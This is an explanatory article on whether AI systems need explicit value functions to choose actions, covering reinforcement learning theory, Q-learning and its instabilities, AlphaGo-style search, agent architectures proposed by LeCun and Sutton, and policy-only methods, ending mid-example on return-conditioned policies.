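# Do AI systems need an explicit value function to choose actions?

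## What a value function is and what it would mean to need one

A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation, or after a given action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In that field, value is defined as the total reward expected from some point onward. A chess program that puts White's chances of winning at 70 per cent in the current position is using a value function. Some AI systems compute such an estimate for every available action and take the action with the highest. Others, including most language models, map the situation directly to an action. These language models turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and no step of that computation was designed to forecast how well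 the finished answer will turn out.

Reinforcement learning developed around value functions, and some of its founders still consider them indispensable. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work in the field, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* that "we need a value function" as one of an agent's four parts. The other three are a policy, a perception component and a model of how the world responds to actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that he expects value functions to make training more efficient. But he thinks that anything you can do with them you can also do without them, "just more slowly".

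In practice, the field has mostly gone the second way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without a learned value function, partly because one is usually about as large as the model it helps to train. By September 2026, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) described the whole field as having converged on similar methods, though other researchers were trying to reverse the change, for instance in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). Whether the success of these models shows that value functions are unnecessary depends on what value functions are meant to do and what counts as having one.

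### The basic terms

In the standard picture, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent is in some *state*, meaning the information it has about its situation, and takes an *action*. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses each action by its *policy*, written $\pi$, which is a rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy can be a lookup table, a neural network or an elaborate search, and it may or may not use value estimates.

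The *return* is the total reward from some point onward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step, as 9 if it arrives one step later, and as 8.1 one step after that. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. Tasks that are sure to end don't need discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

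A single run of a policy from a starting point to the end of the task (a *rollout*) produces one return. The value function is the average over all the rollouts that might happen, weighted by how likely they are. It comes in two versions, one for states and one for actions taken in states:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s, a\,]$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes the return, which is the reward collected in one run, from the value, which is a prediction of that return. The *advantage*, $Q - V$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state.

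The superscript $\pi$ shows that a value always depends on how the agent will behave. For example, a winning position in chess is worth little to a player who is about to blunder.

What makes values tractable is that they obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

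Here $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment responds to action $a$ with reward $r$ and next state $s'$. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the ways the environment might respond. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions: $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. The recursion lets a learner check a long-range prediction one step at a time. The learner can also use the next estimate to correct the current one without waiting for the outcome, which is called *bootstrapping*.

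In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, the neuroscientists Fox and Loewenstein (2025) list assumptions behind the equation, including full observability, exponential discounting, indifference to risk, and a "Markovian" environment, one whose current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. They argue that the notion of value itself needs rethinking when these assumptions fail. One can still average the returns that follow a given history, but the step-by-step recursion may no longer hold.

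A language model writing an answer fits this framework fairly well. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The reward is commonly a single number given at the end. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) defines the value of a partial answer as the expected final reward given the text so far, with no discounting. If a correct proof earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the value of half a proof is the probability that this model will finish it correctly. The Markov condition is easy to satisfy here because the state is the entire text, but it is harder to satisfy for an agent working on a live website, where the server holds information the agent never receives.

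### A worked example

An example task has two states, A and B. In A, the agent can "take" a reward of 1, which ends the task, or "wait", which gives no reward and leads to B. In B, it can choose "safe" for a guaranteed reward of 2, or "gamble" for a reward of 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Either choice in B ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q under the best policy |
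|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | end | 1 |
| A | wait | 0 | B | 1.8 |
| B | safe | 2 | end | 2 |
| B | gamble | 5 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | end | 1.5 |

We can calculate the values by working backwards from B. In B, the safe action is worth 2 and the gamble is worth $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, so the best policy chooses the safe action and $V^*(B) = 2$. In A, waiting is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which is more than the 1 available there.

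An agent that always gambled in B would have $V(B) = 1.5$, so waiting would be worth 1.35 to it. That is still more than the 1 it could take in A, so it should wait as well. With a discount factor of 0.6, however, waiting is worth 1.2 to an agent that will play safe in B and 0.9 to one that will gamble, so only the gambler should take the money in A. The two agents face the same options in A, and their best choices differ because they will act differently in B.

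With a discount factor of 0.9 again, we can build two agents. One stores the four numbers in the last column and, in each state, takes the action with the larger number. The other stores no numbers, only the instruction "wait, then safe". Both wait, then play safe, and collect 2 every time, so an observer could not tell from their behavior which one stores the numbers.

The numbers could also have been quite different without anyone noticing. Suppose the first agent had stored 20 for safe and 15 for the gamble. Each is wrong by a factor of ten, and the agent still plays safe. Suppose instead that it had stored 1.7 for safe and 1.8 for the gamble. Each is off by only 0.3, and the agent gambles. For an agent that always takes the top-rated option, all that counts is the order in which its estimates rank the places it could go next, as *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*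 (2025), an older paper recently put online, points out. Accuracy as such buys it nothing. (The paper goes on to skip the estimates and search for a good policy directly.)

The two agents can behave differently if the task changes. If A had a third option, an immediate payment of 1.5 that ends the task, the agent with the numbers could compare 1.5 with its stored 1.8 and decline. The agent with the instruction couldn't make that comparison. It would keep waiting, which is correct for this offer, but it would also keep waiting if the offer were 100. The stored numbers don't help with every change, though. If the odds of the gamble rose from 0.3 to 0.5, making it worth 2.5, neither agent would adjust until its stored numbers or instruction were updated.

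### Reward, value, utility and reward models

Waiting in A earns a reward of 0 but has a value of 1.8. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would take the reward of 1 and never reach B. In B, every action ends the task, so an action's value is its average immediate reward. Fox and Loewenstein note that one-step tasks like B dominate behavioural experiments, and suspect that this has encouraged a mistaken belief that some learning methods use only immediate reward.

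Utility is an older idea, from economics and decision theory. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to rank them, and an agent that maximises utility picks the option with the highest average utility. A value function instead assigns numbers to points along the way to an outcome. The two can also rank risky options differently. Suppose somebody in B cares about the square of the payment, so that 5 counts as 25 and 2 counts as 4. The gamble then averages 7.5, compared with 4 for safe, so that person should gamble. A value function computed from the original rewards would still rank safe higher, because it adds up rewards and averages them without adjusting for risk. Changing the rewards to 25 and 4 removes the conflict, and the value function then predicts expected utility. Some theorems show that any agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it maximised some utility function,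 but they concern how the choices can be described, and the agent with no numbers in it could meet their conditions.

When developers train a language model on human preferences, people can't grade every answer by hand, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. *PS-PPO* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model supplies the rewards and a separate value network helps turn them into updates to the policy. Developers can remove the value network and keep the reward model. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method of this kind, in which the reward model scores every answer in a group and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group average. So a language model trained "without a value function" may still have been scored by a reward model throughout its training.

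The distinction between a reward model and a value function blurs once an answer is complete, because nothing is left to predict and the answer's value is just its expected score. *Unlocking the Critic* relies on this overlap when it freezes a well-trained value network and uses the network's output as the only reward in further training. Patel suggested to Sutskever that one could call a language model acting as a judge a value function. On the definitions here, the judge is serving as a reward model if it marks a finished essay, but it is producing a value estimate if it estimates, halfway through an attempt, how likely the attempt is to succeed.

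### Needed for what?

Venkatraman and colleagues sort the uses of value functions into choosing actions, training a policy, and guiding a search through possible futures. A system could need a value function for one of these uses but not the others.

The agent that stores "wait, then safe" acts as well as anything can in its task without consulting any estimates, so at least in this small case, choosing actions doesn't require an explicit value function. But the example leaves out where the instruction came from. Somebody had to compare 1.8 with 1, or else try the options and keep what worked.

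Learning is therefore a separate question, and the dispute about it is partly about words. REINFORCE is a classic algorithm that runs a policy to the end of the task and then makes the actions it took more or less likely according to the return. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a paper about training trading strategies, treats it as a plain case of learning without constructing a value function. Fox and Loewenstein hold that such methods don't need value to act but still need it to learn, since the observed return is itself a one-sample estimate of $Q$. They call this value "volatile" because the learner uses it for an update and then discards it. Both descriptions of the algorithm are accurate, but they differ over whether a number counts as a value if it isn't stored and no component was trained to predict it.

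A program that plans in the two-state task can follow every branch to its end and add up the rewards, so it needs no value estimates. A chess program has too many lines to follow them all to the end of the game, so it has to stop partway and assign a number to the position it has reached. That number is a value estimate, even if the programmer calls it something else.

An observer may find it convenient to describe the rule-following agent as "valuing" waiting more than taking. That description can summarize the agent's behavior well and even help predict it, but only the observer might need a value function here.

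For each of these jobs, a value function might be necessary in principle or might only save effort, which is the distinction behind Sutskever's "just more slowly". The gamble in B shows how large the saving can be. It pays 1.5 on average, but each try yields 5 or nothing, so a learner that tried each option once and kept the winner would choose the gamble only three times in ten. The payments have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so it takes 21 tries before the typical error in their average shrinks to 0.5, the true gap between the options, and 84 before it shrinks to half that. A stored estimate preserves the result of all those tries. Venkatraman and colleagues describe this as the purpose of value functions, to predict returns without "expensive and noisy" sampling each time. Eighty-four tries are easy to run for a simple gamble, but if each try is a programming task that takes hours,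 repeated sampling can eventually exceed any realistic budget, even where it would work in principle.

### Explicit and implicit value

An *explicit* value estimate is one that an identifiable component computes and the system uses. The table of four numbers is one example. Another is a *critic*, a value function that developers learn alongside a policy and use to train it, though the finished model normally acts without the critic. *Implicit* value is value information that one can infer from a system's behaviour or decode from its internal activity, although nobody built a component to output it.

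We can learn only a little about an agent's values from its behaviour alone. If we see it wait and then choose the safe option, we can conclude that, assuming it has values and acts on them, it ranks waiting at least as high as taking and the safe option at least as high as the gamble. Infinitely many tables of numbers satisfy these two inequalities, including the one with 20 and 15.

Language models may encode value implicitly. Patel asked Sutskever whether something like a value function might arise from pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Sutskever thought it could, but found it "not 100% obvious". *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, a later phase, works without a critic because the model's updates already contain a signal like the gradient of a value function. It claims that the match is exact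 in an idealised differentiable setting and approximate in real language models. Even if that is right, it shows only that the training signal contains value information, not that the finished model computes a value estimate and acts on it.

Decoding a value from an agent's internal activity similarly doesn't show that the agent uses it to choose. If the rule-following agent had a spare memory cell that contained 1.8 but was connected to nothing, a researcher would find the exact value of waiting in A there, yet erasing it would leave every choice the same. The agent with the table also contains 1.8, but its choice in A depends on that number, and lowering it to 0.5 makes the agent take the money.

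## Choosing actions by comparing estimated values

We found the four stored numbers in the two-state task by working backwards from rules we already knew. An agent that doesn't know the rules can learn the same numbers by trial and error. The classic method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

### Q-learning on the two-state task

The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state, and all the estimates can start at zero. Each time it takes an action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$, it revises one of them:

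$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The first two terms in the brackets add up to the *target*, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current estimates. If the action ended the task, the target is just the reward. The whole bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, which is the target minus the old estimate. The step size $\alpha$ sets what fraction of this error one update corrects.

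Suppose the step size is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent waits in A and then plays safe in B. Waiting gives no reward and the estimates in B are still zero, so the target for waiting is 0 and its estimate stays at 0. Playing safe gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, so its estimate rises halfway from 0 to 2, to 1. On the second run, the target for waiting is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and its estimate rises to 0.45.

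| After run | Estimate for "wait" in A | Estimate for "safe" in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.88 |
| many | 1.8 | 2 |

The payment in B affects the estimate in A only from the second run on, because it must first change the estimate for B. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it has also taken the money in A often enough to bring the estimate for that action close to 1. After three runs, the estimate for waiting is 0.9, so the agent would take the money, but after four it is 1.24, so the agent would wait.

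An agent that always picked the highest estimate from the beginning could get stuck, though. If it took the money on its first run, its estimate for that action would rise to 0.5 while its estimate for waiting stayed at 0, and it would never reach B. To avoid this, agents usually choose a small fraction of their actions at random while they are learning.

Random actions do limited harm to the estimates. If the agent gambles in B and wins nothing, the estimate for waiting in A doesn't fall, because its target uses the best action in B rather than the one the agent took. The agent is learning the values of a better policy than the one it is following. Researchers call this *off-policy* learning, and it also lets an agent learn from experience it gathered under earlier policies.

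### From a table to a network

A table works for two states, but a video game has far more possible screens than any table could list. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), presented in 2013 and more fully in 2015, replaced the table with a neural network that can estimate values for screens it has never processed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the network, which had about 1.5 million parameters, took in the last four frames of an Atari game and produced one estimated value for each action. Training on one game took 200 million frames, or about a week on a single graphics processor.

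Two additions made this method work much better. In experience replay, DQN stored past transitions and trained on random samples of them. It also computed its targets with a second copy of the network, the *target network*, which stayed fixed between periodic updates so that the targets wouldn't shift with every training step. With these additions, DQN reached human-level scores on many Atari games. It chose its moves as the table-based agent does, by taking the action with the highest estimated value.

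### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Picking the action with the highest estimated value tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one estimate is +1, so the higher estimate averages 0.5.

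The bias grows with the number of actions. If the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and all $m$ actions are equally good, van Hasselt and colleagues give the average overestimate as $(m-1)/(m+1)$. That is 0.33 for two actions, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. They also show that errors from any source can produce the bias, so it can occur even in a perfectly predictable game if the network is inaccurate.

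Q-learning then passes the overestimate back to earlier states. In the two-state task, one lucky gamble at a step size of 0.5 raises the estimate for gambling from 0 to 2.5, which is more than the safe option is worth. The target for waiting in A becomes 2.25, although the true value is 1.8. These errors can change which action ranks first because, in practice, they differ between states and actions. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the agent's choices would stay the same.

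Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether this happened in DQN by comparing its estimates with the discounted rewards the trained agents actually collected. In the six games they show, the estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly so. In the two most extreme games, scores fell at about the time the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to pick the best next action and a second to rate it. In the example with errors of +1 and −1, a second, independent set of estimates would correctly rate the chosen action at 0 on average. Double DQN scored much higher than DQN on several games. But the second network is an older copy of the first, so their errors are related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial.

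### When the estimates run away

Value learning can also fail more dramatically, with estimates that grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains how, using a standard example with two states and one adjustable parameter $w$. The estimated value is $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. The first state leads to the second and every reward is 0, so the correct setting is $w = 0$.

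Suppose $w$ starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and only the first state is updated. Its estimate is 1 and its target is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so the update raises $w$. This raises the second state's estimate by twice as much as the first's, which moves the target further from the first state's estimate. At a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and 30 updates make it ten times as large.

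Updates to the second state would correct this. Suppose this state leads only back to itself, as in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Each update to it then lowers $w$ half as much as an update to the first state raises it, so the learner needs more than two updates to the second state for each update to the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, it needs about 25. An agent that learns only from its current behavior gets far more than that, because it never leaves the second state after entering it. An agent that learns from stored data may get too few if the data contain the two states in different proportions than it would encounter itself.

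Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination behind this divergence the *deadly triad*. It consists of function approximation (one set of parameters covering many states), bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Storing values in a table avoids the problem because changing one entry doesn't change the others. Learning from complete returns also avoids it, because the target doesn't depend on any estimate. Giving up off-policy learning usually helps, though *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions an example in which even on-policy learning diverges.

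DQN has all three elements, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, yet it learned to play. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues investigated why by training variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61 per cent of the runs produced estimates beyond that limit. Estimates frequently passed a million, but they typically came back down, and no run diverged without bound. Target networks and longer stretches of real reward before bootstrapping made the problem rarer, while larger networks made it more common, contrary to the researchers' expectations. These results suggest that value learning can still work when all three elements are present, though it is less stable.

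### Very large sets of actions

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also requires a set of actions to compare. An Atari game has at most 18 joystick and button combinations, so DQN can estimate a value for each and pick the highest. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million combined actions. If the settings are continuous, the actions can't all be listed, and the agent has to search for the best one at every step.

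For a language model, the computation needed to compare values depends on what we count as an action. If the action is the next token, the model could produce perhaps 100,000 values and take the largest, which is about as much work as producing the usual 100,000 probabilities. If the action is a whole answer of 100 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ candidates, too many to compare. Choosing one token at a time makes finding the maximum feasible, but the model still has to learn a very large number of values, and the upward bias gets worse as the number of options grows.

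### Looking ahead with a value estimate

An agent with a model of its environment can look several moves ahead and evaluate the resulting positions instead of relying on its estimate for the current one. In Go, a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly $10^{360}$ sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. A policy can limit it to plausible moves, and a value estimate for the position where the search stops can replace searching the moves that follow.

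The Go program AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used a single network with two outputs: a probability for each move and a value for the position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero chooses a move. The program grows a tree of possible continuations through many simulations, each with three steps.

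1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the highest $Q + U$ until reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet. Here $Q$ is the average value found so far below that move, and $U$ is a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of earlier visits.
2. Run the network once on the new position to get its value and the probabilities of the moves that follow.
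3. Add the new value to the average $Q$ of every move along the path.

The bonus makes the search try moves that the policy favours. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits it, so the search then chooses the move less often unless its estimated value is high. A move with probability 0.6 starts with six times the bonus of a move with probability 0.1. After five visits to the likelier move and none to the other, the two bonuses are equal.

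After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses a move based on how often it visited each one. It doesn't directly pick the move with the highest value, although the values largely determine how often it visits each move.

Training repeats a loop. The program plays against itself, using the search for both sides, and records each position, the search's move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the eventual winner $z$. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

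$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value $v$ towards the actual result of the game. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards those of the search, which are usually better, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, which gives the network better move probabilities to train on. Because the value target is the final result and not another estimate, this loop avoids the bootstrapping that makes Q-learning unstable.

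AlphaZero applied nearly the same loop to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match in which AlphaZero won 28 games against the leading program, Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. Stockfish also scored positions with a value function, but human experts had written and tuned it by hand. The match therefore compared two kinds of value estimate and two kinds of search, and did not test whether a program could do without either.

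### How much the search adds

AlphaGo Zero provides a more direct comparison. Its developers entered the bare network in a tournament, where it played the move it gave the highest probability, without search. Its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the complete program. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 per cent of games. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the bare network would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the complete program.

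The bare network was still a strong player. It finished only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, which ran on 176 graphics processors. It had also learned its moves by copying a search that used value estimates, so its strength is no evidence that a program could learn to play this well without them. (Later networks for chess play well without search too.)

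The comparison also removes the search and the value estimate together, so we can't use it to measure how much the value estimate contributed. A search can score positions without a value network by running rollouts from each one and recording who won. The original AlphaGo used both a value network and rollouts, and averaged their results. Silver and colleagues tested versions with one of the two switched off, allowing each version five seconds per move on the same machine.

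| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search, positions scored by the value network | 2,177 |
| Search, positions scored by rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search, positions scored by both | 2,890 |

Complete rollouts could therefore replace the value network. The version with rollouts did slightly better in this tournament, and won 61 per cent of its games against the version with the value network. A version that used both was much stronger than either. The researchers' explanation is that the value network approximated the outcomes of games between strong players, while the rollouts gave the exact outcomes of games between weaker ones.

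The rollouts were weak because they had to be fast. AlphaGo used a simple policy that took 2 microseconds per move and matched human experts' moves 24 per cent of the time. The full policy network matched them 57 per cent of the time but took 3 milliseconds, or 1,500 times as long. Rollouts with the strong policy would have been slightly more accurate than the value network, but one evaluation by the value network needed only 1/15,000 of the computation. The researchers averaged 100 rollouts per position, and 100 games of 150 moves would take 15,000 runs of a network.

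That saving required extra computation beforehand, to train the value network. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions are nearly identical and share one outcome. They solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking a single position from each. This only had to be done once, whereas rollouts have to be run at every position the program searches. AlphaGo Zero, which had a better network, dropped rollouts.

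Even the version with rollouts used value estimates. It kept a running average of results for every move in its tree and used those averages to decide where to search next. It had no learned value function, but it computed new explicit values for each decision and discarded most of them afterwards. Given unlimited time, this method converges on perfect play.

### Planning without knowing the rules

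Rollouts also need a simulator that stays accurate to the end of the task. In a board game, the rules serve as the simulator. A robot or an office assistant has no such simulator, and if it learns a model of its surroundings, small errors may compound with every simulated step. A value estimate lets it end the rollout after a few steps.

DeepMind's MuZero chooses actions by comparing estimated values. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an imagined action and produces the next internal state and a reward. The third turns any internal state into move probabilities and a value. MuZero runs the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but it searches through these internal states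 instead of real positions.

MuZero's model is trained only to predict the reward, the policy and the value, over five imagined steps at a time. Its internal state can leave out anything irrelevant to these predictions, so it doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen. Value therefore helps determine what the model represents, in addition to scoring the ends of branches.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record on the 57 Atari games. Atari games can be long and give rewards along the way, so MuZero went back to bootstrapping for them. Its value target was the reward over several steps plus the search's estimate of the value of what came after.

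The researchers also tested what the search contributed by replacing MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and turning off the search in the game Ms. Pac-Man. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that the search gives a better training signal than Q-learning's noisy and biased targets. In a fully trained MuZero, though, searching before each move helped a lot in Go but only a little in Atari, where the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played the Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy alone. The policy had apparently learned most of what the search could add, so in those games the value estimates mattered more for training the policy than for choosing moves.

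### Designs that require a value component

Some researchers think that any capable agent should contain a value estimate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed such a design in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He starts from the claim that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn not to take a turn too fast. He attributes the difference to world models, which let people predict that a car will skid without experiencing it.

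A world model predicts outcomes but does not evaluate them, so LeCun adds a *cost module* with two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is fixed by design and measures the agent's immediate discomfort, much like a negative reward. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of built-in behavioural constraints as examples. The *trainable critic* predicts future intrinsic cost, which makes it a value function with the sign reversed. The agent trains it on remembered situations and the costs that followed them.

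The agent proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module adds up the expected discomfort. Every part is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the total, and adjust the whole sequence to reduce the total. It then carries out the first action or the first few. The agent doesn't have to list every possible action, at least when the actions are continuous, but it may settle on a sequence that is only better than similar ones. Like AlphaZero's value output, the critic is needed because predictions have to stop somewhere and discomfort may come after that point.

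In this design, value estimates select the actions. But LeCun's slides from the same year also describe a faster mode, in which the agent uses its planned actions to train a policy and then acts directly from that policy. An agent in that mode would choose actions without using its critic, much like MuZero with a single simulation. LeCun presented the architecture as a vision to work towards. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue it at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence.

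The four-part agent that Sutton described to Patel also appears in his earlier paper, *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), which arrives at the four parts by looking for what several disciplines share. Sutton equates value functions with "cost-to-go" functions in control theory, utility functions in economics, secondary reinforcers in psychology and an interpretation of dopamine signals in neuroscience. The agreement is somewhat looser than this list suggests, since an economist's utility function often ranks final outcomes rather than forecasting reward from a point along the way. Even perfect agreement would only show that many fields have found the idea useful. Sutton acknowledges that few agents have all four parts in fully developed form.

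He also argues that stored values are useful because the agent can recall them as quickly as an intuition and use them to improve its policy. When the agent plans, its model of the world predicts where an action would lead, the value function rates that outcome, and the agent changes its policy to favour actions with good predicted outcomes.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), they want to build an agent that learns continuously from its own experience on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives the target size as a trillion parameters. Sutton thinks current deep-learning methods must be thoroughly reworked to achieve this, so the programme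 depends on much more than adding a value function to existing models.

In Sutton's design, however, the policy picks the action, and the value function only helps to change the policy. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, which describes his research programme, gives every policy a value function "that is used to learn it", but also states that perception and a policy "can serve as a minimal agent" by themselves.

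## Choosing actions without consulting a value estimate

An agent with only perception and a policy can choose an action in one step of computation. Its policy network takes in the state and produces a score $z_a$ for each action. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

The agent then samples from these probabilities or takes the most probable action. The temperature $T$ controls how much the choice varies. In state B of the two-state task, scores of 2 for safe and 0 for the gamble give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 0.98 and 0.02. A language model repeats this computation for every token it writes.

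The scores don't have to predict reward, even though they look like action values. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas adding 100 to two correct value estimates would make both wrong.

### Imitation and evolution

The simplest way to get a policy is to copy one. In *behavioural cloning*, developers collect states and the actions a demonstrator took in them, then train a network to give those actions high probability. The demonstrator may have compared values carefully, but the clone learns only which action they chose. If nine out of ten demonstrators play safe in B, a perfect clone that samples its actions will gamble there one time in ten.

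A policy cloned from demonstrations can also perform poorly in states the demonstrator never reached. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe this problem for chess networks that learn from games played with search. Without search, the network plays worse and reaches different positions, so its training examples are less representative of its own games.

Evolutionary methods work without a demonstrator by trying many settings of a controller's parameters and keeping the ones that do well over complete games. In the cross-entropy method, for example, a program draws random parameter settings, plays several games with each, and draws new settings from around the best ones. Much of the work on evolutionary methods used Tetris. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) reviews the history of research on the game.

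These Tetris controllers do compare numbers. They rate every possible placement of the falling piece with a weighted sum of features and choose the highest. Pierre Dellacherie, by his own account an average player, tuned one by hand:

$$-4 \times \text{holes} - \text{wells} - \text{row transitions} - \text{column transitions} - \text{landing height} + \text{eroded cells}$$

Transitions are changes between full and empty squares, and the eroded cells term raises the score of a placement that helps complete rows. A controller using this formula cleared an average of 660,000 lines per game. Evolved controllers with a few more features reached 35 million.

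An agent can pick the highest-rated action without having a value function in the sense of an estimate of expected return. The controller rates actions by a weighted sum, but that sum doesn't predict how many lines it will clear. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the controller's play unchanged, and evolution never compares the sum with the final score.

Early programs that learned actual value estimates for Tetris did far worse, clearing a few thousand lines, but they used cruder features. With one such set of features, two value-based methods cleared about 2,800 and 4,500 lines, and a method that adjusted the policy directly cleared about 6,800. Small differences in implementations of the game change scores a lot, so these gaps may not mean much. Among controllers that aren't given the next piece in advance, the best result in the review is 51 million lines, from a method that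 estimated action values from rollouts during training and used an evolutionary algorithm to fit a policy to them.

### Asking for a return

Another kind of policy takes the return as an input instead of predicting it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2019, calling it *upside-down reinforcement learning*, and the Decision Transformer of 2021 applied a similar idea to the architecture behind language models. Developers label each step of recorded runs with the return that followed, and the model learns to predict the recorded action from the state and this label. To use the model, they set a high target return and subtract the reward received after each step.

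This works well when actions determine outcomes, but it can fail when outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose the records contain 200 visits to B, with 100 safe choices and 100 gambles that succeeded at exactly the expected rate.

| Return in the records | Safe choices | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 70 |

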